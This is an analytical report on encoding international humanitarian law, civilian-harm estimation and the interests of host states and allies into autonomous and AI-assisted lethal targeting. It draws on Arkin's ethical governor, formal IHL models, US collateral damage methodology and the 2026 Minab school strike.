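# Representing third-party interests and legal norms in autonomous lethal targeting decisions

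## The targeting decision and the parties it affects

A targeting decision determines whether an armed force will attack and, if so, what it will attack, when and with which weapon. Commanders make these decisions with help from intelligence officers, planners and lawyers. Each decision is subject to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties to an armed conflict use force. For decades, armed forces have handed parts of this work to machines, some of which only produce recommendations while others carry out the attack.

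Besides the attacker and the target, a lethal targeting decision affects people who live nearby, the state whose territory the attack hits, allies whose bases or intelligence the attacker relied on, and other states that will judge the attack afterwards. Anyone judging whether a machine could be trusted with the decision needs to know what the decision consists of and how these parties' interests enter into it.

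### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and find it, in varying words, at the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch. People still activate the weapon and may have described in advance the kinds of object it should look for. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts, a weapon can still count as autonomous when an operator sets the parameters of the target. But the user may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains.

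The definition is broad because it depends on whether a person or the weapon picks the target, and has little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is. Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers missile interception systems that have existed for decades, and even landmines. It also covers weapons that a human can switch off. *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. The commander can turn it off at any moment, but it is autonomous because it picks its own targets while it is on. Remotely flown drones fall outside the definition. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, loitering munitions, which wait in the air before they strike, also fall outside it if a person has already chosen the target.

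A weapon can also kill people without being aimed at them. According to Lundgren and Wood, the wording the UN experts agreed on in 2026 refers to engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. They object that this hardly narrows the category, since debris from an object destroyed in the air can fall on an inhabited area. The objection matters a good deal for third parties, meaning anyone whose interests the attack affects other than the attacking force and its intended target.

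A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, estimates or courses of action to a human who decides. *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a simple example, a computer vision program that draws the operator's attention to notable objects in view but cannot respond to them.

In practice, this distinction is harder to maintain. If software nominates targets faster than a person can examine them, a human gives the recorded approval but the software has done most of the selecting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates the action to systems in which AI initiates it and a human monitors. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike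 targets. Both accounts can be true, since the official described the present and the doctrine concerns the future. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software-run kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, a decision-support tool could be one component of a weapon.

The same component can also serve in both roles. A program that compares expected civilian harm with expected military benefit might advise a commander or run inside an armed drone, with no change to its code. A reviewer therefore learns more by asking whether a person or a machine performs each function than by relying on the system's label. Outsiders often cannot answer that question even after an attack because, according to Anews, public information does not always establish how far humans were involved.

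### The targeting cycle

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) derived a list of targeting functions from NATO's standard targeting procedure. They wanted to know whether a machine could in principle perform the legal tests that commanders perform, so they marked where each test occurs in the procedure and arrived at six steps.

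1. Goal analysis. The commander works out what higher levels of command want to achieve. No legal test applies yet, but the goals shape what will later count as an advantage.
2. Target analysis. Staff identify possible targets and ask whether each is a lawful one. They make a first estimate of the military advantage (the concrete and direct military benefit they expect from the attack) and of the incidental harm (civilian death, injury or damage from an attack directed at a lawful target).
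3. Capability analysis. Staff compare the available options, where an option is a combination of target, weapon and means of delivery. The estimates become more specific. Staff discard illegal weapons, test whether the harm would be excessive, and look for ways to reduce it.
4. Capability assignment. The commander matches a chosen option to the target.
5. Execution. From assignment up to the strike itself, the force repeats the earlier tests in finer detail. If a change in circumstances invalidates an earlier conclusion, the attack may not proceed.
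6. Assessment. The force examines what the attack did, looks for violations and takes measures against their repetition. This requires a record from which someone can reconstruct why the attack went ahead.

Zurek and colleagues cite the common view that when a commander delegates some of these steps to a machine, human judgement moves earlier in the cycle, to the decision to activate the device. The tests are repeated before execution because circumstances change, but at activation the commander can only anticipate those changes. If the weapon then searches for hours before it attacks, only the machine can repeat the tests during that time.

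### The three rules, and limits from elsewhere

The legal tests come from three rules in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol binds only states that have joined it, and the United States has not, but the core of all three rules is also customary law.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 states the principle, and Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52(2) sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because the test depends on the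 circumstances at the time, a civilian object that becomes a military objective through its use can lose that status when the use ends, whereas a tank remains a military objective. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike.

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects which would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, so the attack's legality depends on what was foreseeable beforehand, not on how the strike turned out. The article gives no number for "excessive", so anyone who models the rule formally has to choose a criterion.

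Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning to civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it. Under Article 57(3), an attacker choosing between military objectives that offer a similar advantage must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

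None of these duties passes to the machine. The draft from the GGE on LAWS places IHL obligations on states, parties to the conflict and individuals, and Zurek and colleagues hold that the commander stays responsible regardless of what he or she delegates.

A force may lack the authority to carry out an attack that satisfies all three rules. The host state, whose territory, bases or airspace the force uses, may have consented to only some operations. Alliance agreements may divide up who decides what, and a coalition member may impose a national caveat, a limit on what its forces, bases or intelligence may be used for. Rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when and how it may use force, are often stricter than the law. Whoever set one of these limits can change it, but no commander or ally can waive the rule on distinction.

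The design that Zurek and colleagues propose shows how easily a model can omit such limits. It has separate modules for distinction, proportionality, minimising harm, choosing between comparable targets, the commander's goals, and treaty obligations. Its two main values are military advantage and civilian well-being. The treaty module filters options by features such as weapon type and could perhaps be extended to cover a host state's conditions, but no module takes consent as an input. This omission is not a flaw in a model of IHL, but it means that a system could pass every test in the model and still attack where the host state had forbidden it.

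### A strike near a clinic

In an invented case, an armed group keeps ammunition in a former grain warehouse at the edge of a town. The town is in a partner state, which allows a foreign force to attack the group there provided that the state's defence ministry approves any strike within 500 metres of a medical facility. A clinic 150 metres from the warehouse holds about forty patients and staff by day and about six at night. An ally supplies the aerial imagery with a caveat that it may be used to target objects but not individual people. The force could strike by day, when it is confident that the ammunition is there, or wait until night, by which time the group may have moved some of it.

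This report will return to this strike as it discusses each kind of limit. The layout is realistic. NDTV reports a Pentagon investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children.

The parties with something at stake are these:

| Party | What it has at stake | In the invented strike |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians near the target | Life, health, homes and possessions | Patients, clinic staff and neighbours |
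| Civilians further away | Services on which they depend | People in the district who have no other clinic |
| The host state | Authority over its territory, the safety of its population, its standing with its own public | The partner state and its defence ministry |
| Allies | Control over how others use their forces, bases and intelligence, and possible responsibility for the result | The state that supplied the imagery |
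| Other states | Stability in the region, and the precedent that the attack sets | Neighbouring states, and governments that will judge whether the strike was lawful |

Civilians further away belong in the table because Zurek and colleagues define incidental harm to include foreseeable indirect effects as well as direct ones. Fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight don't fit the table well, because they began as targets but the law now protects them. The ICRC counts them among the people whom autonomous weapons aimed at humans would put at risk.

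The warehouse is a military objective because of its present use, unlike a tank or a military radar, which is one by nature. The ICRC wants a future treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives by nature, arguing that these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike. If states adopted that proposal, a force could still attack the warehouse, but not with an autonomous weapon.

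### Four kinds of input

The considerations in this case differ in logical form, and a system that represents them all in the same form will fail in predictable ways.

Some legal norms are prohibitions, which work as hard constraints, meaning that they rule out an option whatever its benefits. For example, the force may not direct an attack at the clinic, however valuable the ammunition is.

The partner state's approval is a permission. It resembles a prohibition in that the strike may not go ahead without it, but it depends on an act by someone with the authority to approve the strike. The ministry can grant approval, refuse it, attach conditions or withdraw it. No sensor reading or calculation can replace that act, and if the ministry has not replied, the force does not have permission.

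Before the strike, the force can only predict, with more or less uncertainty, how many people will be in the clinic and whether the stored ammunition will explode and damage the building. These questions have right answers, which investigators may be able to establish afterwards.

Someone also has to decide how heavily the expected harm counts against the loss of the ammunition to the armed group, and how much strain on relations with the partner state the force should accept. More data will not settle these questions. Zurek and colleagues observe that every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but that it is far less clear whether, or by how much, a farmer's death is less grave than a health care worker's.

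One rule can draw on several of these kinds. Proportionality requires predicting a strike's harm and advantage and weighing one against the other, and it prohibits the strike if the harm would be excessive. A casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval, makes a permission depend on a prediction. This makes mistakes in translation easy. If a designer encodes the ministry's refusal as a penalty, the system will override it whenever the target is valuable enough. If a designer treats every strike below the casualty threshold as acceptable, the system will skip the weighing that proportionality requires.

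Every input must be observed, predicted and valued before it can properly affect the decision. For the clinic, someone or something must establish that the building is a clinic, predict who will be inside and what the strike will do to them, and decide how much that harm should count. The same three steps apply to the ministry's approval. The force must find out whether the ministry has given it, judge whether it will still be valid and cover the strike if the force waits until night, and treat it as binding rather than as one factor among others.

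Each operation can fail while the other two succeed. If the clinic has opened a second ward next to the warehouse since the imagery was taken a week ago, the forecast and the weighing may both be sound, but they are based on the town as it was then. If the imagery is current, the estimate may still leave out the explosion of the stored ammunition. Or the force may forecast the damage correctly but record it as damage to one small building, giving no weight to the fact that the district has no other clinic.

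The design by Zurek and colleagues separates evaluation from the legal tests. One part generates options, predicts their results and evaluates them, and another applies the legal tests to the first part's output. For the purposes of the paper, they assume that the machine can generate the options and recognise unlawful targets, though they acknowledge that such recognition is hard in practice. They see the key difficulty as evaluating the results, rather than the tests themselves. This seems right. In all three versions of the clinic strike, the legal tests could run exactly as written and classify the attack as lawful, so a reviewer who checked only the tests would find no error. Evidence that the system recognises buildings well would also not show that it puts the right weight on losing one.

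## Encoding who and what may not be attacked

A hard constraint works as a filter. The system generates its options and discards any that violate a prohibition before it compares their benefits. In the model by Zurek and colleagues, an option must pass every test before the model ranks it by military advantage. If no option passes, no lawful attack meets the commander's goals.

The filter itself takes a few lines of logic. Its inputs are harder to get right, and how hard depends on the prohibition.

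### Lists, emblems, weapons and boundaries

The simplest prohibition to encode is a list of places. In US targeting doctrine, this is the no-strike list, which holds objects such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies. A separate restricted target list holds valid targets that the force may attack only under stated conditions. A program can compare a proposed aim point with thousands of entries almost instantly, and its accuracy does not decline over a long night. But it can only find what someone has entered. A clinic that opened in a private house last month has had legal protection since it opened, but it will not be on the list until an analyst adds it.

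Emblems offer a check that does not depend on the list. Medical buildings and vehicles may display a red cross, red crescent or red crystal, a blue and white shield marks cultural property, and three orange circles mark dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. An image classifier could learn these signs. A detected emblem should stop the attack, but the absence of one should never count as permission, because a hospital without an emblem is equally protected.

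Hospitals can also lose their protection if people use them for acts harmful to the enemy outside their humanitarian function, but normally only after the attacker has given a warning and it has been ignored. A machine that treats every hospital as protected is therefore stricter than the law. That seems a reasonable simplification, since a commander can still consider the rare exception.

For weapon bans, Zurek and colleagues use a set of forbidden parameters. An option passes if none of its features, such as the type of ammunition, belongs to the set. This suits the ban on chemical weapons, which depends only on the type of weapon. The contents of the set vary by state, because some treaties bind only their members. A party to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions would have to include those weapons, but the United States, which has not joined, would not have to. Other treaties restrict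 a weapon without banning it. A 1980 protocol, for instance, prohibits dropping incendiary weapons from aircraft on a military objective within a concentration of civilians. To apply that rule, the system needs information about the surroundings as well as the weapon.

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers add a function that lets the machine block its own use if a treaty bans the weapon, or if it would be inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. They expect this function to matter rarely, because weapons reviewers should have stopped such a weapon long before it reached a battlefield.

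Rules of engagement also limit where and when a force may attack. They might forbid attacks outside a marked area, after a certain hour or within some distance of a border. A machine with a reliable position fix and clock can apply these limits better than a tired crew can. But the partner state's rule about strikes within 500 metres of a medical facility can work only if the system also has the location of every medical facility.

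### Arkin's ethical governor

In his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the first full proposal for building such constraints into an armed robot. In the same year he, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype in a technical report, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. The governor is named after the device that reduces a steam engine's steam supply when the engine runs too fast. Arkin's governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes actions, and its main job is to suppress proposed attacks that break a rule.

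Each constraint in the prototype is a short record that lists its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin (the laws of war or the rules of engagement), whether it is active on the current mission, a plain-language description and a logical condition. For example, the condition for cultural property becomes true when the robot has identified a target that is too close to a known landmark.

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements that the conditions can use, such as what the target is and what stands near it.
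2. It checks the prohibitions. If an action violates any active prohibition, the governor suppresses it.
3. It looks for an obligation to use force, such as an order to attack a certain class of target in a certain area. If it finds none, the robot holds fire.
4. If the action has passed, the governor searches the available weapons, aim points and release positions for a combination that is likely to succeed and keeps civilian damage proportionate.

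Let F₁ to Fₘ be the conditions under which a prohibition is violated, and O₁ to Oₙ the conditions under which an obligation applies. The robot may proceed to the choice of weapon only if

(not F₁ and not F₂ … and not Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ … or Oₙ).

The second bracket matters because nobody can write a prohibition for every case. With prohibitions alone, a robot could attack anything its designers had not thought to forbid. If it also needs an obligation to attack, it holds fire by default.

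The first bracket still has a weakness. If the robot has no information about landmarks near the target, the condition for violating the cultural-property rule is not true, so the action passes even though nobody has established that the area is clear. A safer design would use three values (true, false and unknown) and treat "unknown" as a reason to hold fire. The robot would then hold fire much more often, since information about most places is incomplete.

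Arkin's group demonstrated the governor only on a simulated drone, in a mission-planning program called MissionLab. One scenario drew on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when US forces watched a large group of suspected Taliban at a funeral and held fire under their rules of engagement. In the simulation, the drone found an enemy group in a cemetery and the governor withheld permission to fire. The test confirmed that the constraint logic ran as written, but it could not show that a robot can tell fighters from mourners, because the simulation supplied those facts.

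The same holds for the rest of the architecture. An "ethical adaptor", which restricts the robot's weapons after it has caused more harm than it predicted, also ran in simulation. A "responsibility advisor", which makes operators acknowledge their responsibility before a mission, got as far as a prototype interface. The constraints to be built into each of the robot's behaviours remained a design.

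Zurek and colleagues criticise Arkin's later work for relying purely on hand-written knowledge, with no mechanism for connecting the rules to systems that learn from data. In their own model, learned components can supply the facts, which explicit rules then test. But Zurek and colleagues assume that the machine can recognise unlawful targets, which is the hardest part of distinction, and their model does not represent uncertainty about the target. It assigns probabilities to the results of an attack, but each option either passes or fails the distinction filter. A system built to this design would need a way to turn an uncertain identification into a yes or a no, which the formalism does not include.

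### When status depends on conduct

That step is fairly easy for some targets. Zurek and colleagues expect machines to be able to tell military from civilian aircraft before they can identify direct participation in hostilities. Military and civilian aircraft differ in shape, emissions and flight path, while a civilian who takes up arms may look exactly like one who has not.

The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) sets out a three-part test for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to support one party to the conflict against another. States and scholars dispute parts of the guidance, but applying any version of the test requires a good deal of context.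 A man digging beside a road at night could be planting a bomb or clearing an irrigation channel, and his movements might be identical. Driving ammunition to a firing position would normally count as direct participation, while working in the factory that made it would not. A man with a rifle at his own door may be guarding against looters. A camera can record the digging, the truck and the rifle, but their meaning depends on local custom, earlier events and the person's likely purpose.

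Identification is also harder because civilians lose their protection only while they participate in hostilities. A person correctly identified as a target at noon may be protected again by evening, so an autonomous weapon would have to notice that the person has stopped participating.

A fighter whom the machine may have correctly identified as a target becomes protected when he surrenders. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The law prescribes no single gesture. Fighters raise their hands, drop their weapons, wave cloth or walk slowly into the open, and how they do so varies from place to place. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to an unarmed American drone that was directing naval gunfire. The signal worked because people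 were watching the drone's video and understood it.

A designer could train a system to recognize common gestures of surrender, or a state could announce a signal that its machines would accept. Both would help somewhat. But a fighter who has never heard of the signal still has the right to surrender, and an enemy who knows which gesture stops the machine can misuse it. Feigning surrender in order to kill is unlawful, but it is not rare enough to ignore. If the designer responds by making the system require stronger evidence of surrender, it will fire on some people who are sincerely surrendering.

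The law also protects fighters too wounded or sick to defend themselves, again on the condition that they commit no hostile act. Seen from above, a motionless person could be dead, unconscious, hiding or taking aim. Thermal sensors might show whether the person is alive, but that wouldn't establish whether he can still fight. A weapon that attacks again because its target is still moving would be especially dangerous to the wounded, who may still move.

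Objects can pose similar problems, since a bridge, power station or telephone mast may serve an army and a city at once. On the usual reading of the law, such an object becomes a military objective if it meets both conditions of Article 52(2), and the loss to civilians then counts in the proportionality assessment. A database field that offers only "civilian" and "military" cannot record both the object's military status and its civilian use. If an analyst enters "military" for the bridge, later calculations may omit the ambulances that cross it, and if the analyst enters "civilian", the system will reject an attack that might be lawful. A better record, for the bridge and for the grain warehouse, would hold the military use, the civilian use, the evidence for each and the date of the last observation.

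### Doubt as a threshold

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. If an attacker doubts whether a house, school or other normally civilian object is contributing to military action, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

Neither article gives a probability. States do not read "doubt" literally. A literal reading could rule out nearly every attack, since no identification is perfectly certain. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. In the *Galić* case (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable to believe, on the information available to the attacker, that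 the person was a combatant. The US Department of Defense long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but in 2023 it revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A 2013 US policy set a stricter standard for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, requiring "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be harmed.

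A human commander can apply words like "substantial" and "reasonable" without converting them into numbers. But a classifier typically produces a score, which the software has to compare with a cut-off. By setting that cut-off, the designer decides what counts as "doubt", even if no one has discussed it.

The simplest choice is a fixed threshold. Let q be the probability that the target is lawful, given all the evidence. The system may attack only if q is at least, say, 0.95. Reviewers can understand this rule, test it and check afterwards whether the system followed it. But it applies the same cut-off to an empty missile launcher in a desert and to a house where a family may be asleep. A fixed threshold can also sound stricter than it is. If a force attacks 1,000 targets and each is 99 per cent likely to be lawful, it should expect about ten to be unlawful.

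A threshold can instead vary with the stakes. Let C be the cost of attacking a protected person or object by mistake, and M the cost of sparing a lawful target. Attacking has the lower expected cost if (1 − q)C is less than qM, which gives

q > C / (C + M).

q must exceed 0.9 if a mistaken attack is nine times as bad as a missed opportunity, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad. The system would need more evidence to attack the house than to attack the launcher, as most people would want.

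But the formula also lowers the threshold as the target becomes more valuable. When M equals C, a probability just above one half is enough, and when M is larger than C, the system will attack some targets that are probably civilian. The formula therefore weighs distinction against military advantage. The law allows a commander to weigh civilian harm against military advantage once the target is lawful, but it does not let the advantage make up for doubt about whether the target is lawful. The British declaration allows only the safety of the attacker's own troops to count when there is such doubt, and even that position is controversial.

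A designer can combine the two approaches by setting a fixed minimum, q₀, and letting the stakes raise the threshold above it but never lower it below. The threshold is then the larger of q₀ and C / (C + M). This seems the most defensible version, but someone still has to choose q₀, and no treaty or court has done so.

Any threshold also depends on what q measures. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians, and the force uses it in a town where 20 of 1,000 adults are fighters. It will correctly flag 19 fighters and wrongly flag 49 civilians. A person it flags has only a 28 per cent chance of being a fighter, even though the classifier is 95 per cent accurate. A reviewer would therefore need to know how common lawful targets are where the force will use the weapon.

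Old information needs a similar correction. As an invented example, suppose analysts were 99 per cent sure ten years ago that a building was in military use, and 2 per cent of such buildings change to civilian use each year. If nobody has checked since, the probability that the building is still military is about 81 per cent, so a system that still uses 99 per cent has the wrong value for q.

### The school in Minab

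On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The fullest account of what went wrong is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a higher toll from Iranian state media of 168 children and 14 teachers.

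The school stood on land that had once belonged to the military compound. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, satellite images showed a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base. An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. US targeting data still listed the site as a Guard facility. Officials told Bloomberg that an analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting.

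The Pentagon's targeting systems also carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, but senior commanders approved some strikes anyway because they wanted to move quickly, according to CNN's sources as reported by Straight Arrow News. Aydogan adds that analysts had refreshed the records of mobile and higher-threat targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. This order makes some sense for catching targets that have moved, but it doesn't catch buildings whose use has changed.

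Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not published its findings. In mid-October 2026, officials intended to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The UN's official fact-finding mission on Iran has reported. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), it described the school as clearly identifiable and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective reckless, not merely negligent.

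According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's officials and CNN's sources instead emphasised the outdated record of the facility. Both accounts could be true, because a report about a commander would look more plausible to someone who believed the building belonged to the Guard.

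The role of AI is less clear. US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs for planners and commanders. Staff entered the school site into Maven with its old classification, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. They also said that some personnel relied on the software too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

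No public evidence shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and notes that, according to Central Command's commander, humans kept final authority over targets. The wrong classification came from the database, and the available accounts do not suggest that an AI model produced it. They also do not show how much Maven's processing contributed to the site's place on the list. On the present evidence, AI made it easier to act quickly on a bad record, and some of the people involved mistakenly believed the software was checking that record.

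The rule against attacking schools was not in dispute. Given the same data, Arkin's governor would not have applied the school prohibition, because the record showed no school, and an order to strike Guard facilities would have created the obligation to strike. The filter in Zurek and colleagues' model would also have passed the target. Later tests would have relied on the same error, since a system that has classified a building as a Guard facility may count the people inside as Guard personnel or not count them at all.

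The obvious remedy is to forbid any attack on a fixed site that nobody has checked against recent imagery within a set period. By CNN's account, the databases already produced a similar warning, but commanders could set it aside. A hard constraint would have blocked the strike until someone looked at the site again, and the playground had been visible for years. It would also have shortened the target list on the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A commander who found the list too short could order the constraint switched off, so a reviewer should ask who has the power to do that and whether the system records it.

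Human reviewers might also have caught the error. Civilian-harm specialists had routinely reviewed such targets in recent years, but the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and the team did not review the Minab site. Officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

### Where machines could be more consistent

Arkin argued for the governor on the grounds that people often break the rules. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A machine does not panic, seek revenge or skip the no-strike list to finish sooner. Arkin also argued that a robot can risk waiting because it has no life to protect. In the formula above, this makes M smaller, so the system can require stronger evidence before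 it fires.

The argument is strong for prohibitions that depend on stable, recorded facts. Software can reliably reject a banned munition, prevent firing outside a marked area and check every aim point against a list. It could also cross-check databases. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published figures on how many errors they miss.

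A weapon can most plausibly select targets consistently when they are military by nature and have a distinctive signature, such as incoming missiles, warships, air-defence radars and tanks in open country. The setting matters as much as the object. Kwik and colleagues point out that a weapon that is poor at telling military from civilian objects may still be lawful if its designers intend it to operate underwater, where it might meet few civilian objects. That argument would not hold for the same weapon in a harbour, where it would be likely to meet more of them.

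Machines can misidentify even these targets, which are among the easiest for them to recognise. In 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a returning British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Every battery running the same software may repeat such an error until someone changes the software, whereas a human crew that misreads one aircraft may read the next correctly.

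For buildings that become military through their use, the reply is much weaker. Consistency would have made the strike on the Minab school more certain, unless the system also checked the record against the site. The reply is weakest for people. A force can give a machine a list of named individuals and perhaps a way to recognise their faces, but the list will not show whether the man in view has just put down his weapon.

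## Estimating harm to civilians

Even when a force has correctly identified a lawful target, there may be civilians nearby, so before it attacks, it has to predict how many of them the attack will kill or injure. Armed forces call this collateral damage estimation. They use the result to assess proportionality, and some also use it to determine who may approve the strike.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out the US procedure in detail. The Pentagon has replaced this edition several times, but it is still a good guide to how the procedure works.

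### Five questions and five levels

Analysts have to answer five questions, in this order:

1. Can the force identify the object, with reasonable certainty, as a legitimate target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still achieve the purpose?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably injure or kill?
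5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher level of command need to decide?

In a note to the first question, the Joint Chiefs write that feedback from operations indicated that most incidents of collateral damage came from misidentifying the target. In those cases, as with the school in Minab, answering the later questions can't help much.

Analysts work through the questions at up to five levels of scrutiny. At Level 1, they draw a danger area wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory and look for civilians or protected objects inside it. If they find none, they normally assess the strike as "low" and stop. Otherwise, they go up a level. Levels 2 and 3 shrink the danger area by narrowing the choice of weapon, and Level 4 takes account of nearby buildings and restricts how the force may carry out the attack.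 Each step makes the mission harder for the attacker. Analysts estimate casualties only at Level 5, which they reach when some harm looks unavoidable. Some targets always need a Level 5 estimate, including buildings with both military and civilian uses and plants that could release toxic chemicals.

At the first three levels, a "low" assessment allows for a chance of serious or fatal injury of just under 10 per cent for a person standing outside the danger area. No one would calculate the expected number of such injuries, which would be 1.8 if 20 people stood right at the edge and each faced a 9 per cent chance.

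The Level 5 calculation for each building is simple:

estimated casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the danger radius, and 0.25 if the building only reaches into the outer half. Analysts add up the figures for the buildings and round up to a whole number.

Suppose the clinic near the grain warehouse has 8,000 square feet of floor space, half of it in the outer part of the danger area. With forty people inside by day, the density is 5 per 1,000 square feet, and the estimate is 4 × 5 × 0.25 = 5 casualties. With six people inside at night, the result is 0.75, which rounds up to 1. If a small change in where the analyst draws the line puts one corner of the clinic in the inner half of the danger area, the factor rises from 0.25 to 1. This quadruples the results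 before rounding, to 20 casualties by day and 3 at night.

The formula covers only the effects of the weapon itself, so it would not include the ammunition in the warehouse exploding. According to the Joint Chiefs, the method also assumes that weapons work as designed, and it leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. They warn analysts never to present the result as an expected "casualty count". If a program passes the result to the next stage of a calculation, that warning will be lost unless the designers make the program pass on the uncertainty too.

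### The casualty threshold

Under the 2009 procedure, analysts compare the Level 5 estimate with the non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value, a threshold in the rules of engagement. If the estimate exceeds this threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless one of them has delegated that authority. The 2009 estimate counts the injured as well as the dead, although press accounts often describe the cut-off value as a number of deaths.

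The threshold determines who can approve an attack, but not whether the attack would be lawful. With a threshold of 5, a commander could approve a strike expected to kill three civilians without referring it, but three deaths may well be excessive if the target is a truck of spare tyres. The commander would have to refer a strike expected to kill twelve, though it might be lawful if the target is important enough. The Joint Chiefs distinguish the two issues in their fifth question, which covers both excessive harm and referral.

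The threshold also applies to each strike separately, so a force could carry out 100 strikes, each expected to kill four civilians, without anyone above the local commander approving any of the 400 expected deaths.

The idea dates from the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, a drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran the drone operations cell, recalled that US Central Command later held a conference to agree on limits in advance, partly so that commanders could answer such objections. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, although Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

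Gersten also said that when a strike exceeded the limit, he would wake General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 casualties. By his account, Austin always told him to use his own judgement. If that was typical, referral rarely stopped a strike, though having to wake a four-star general may have discouraged some officers from asking.

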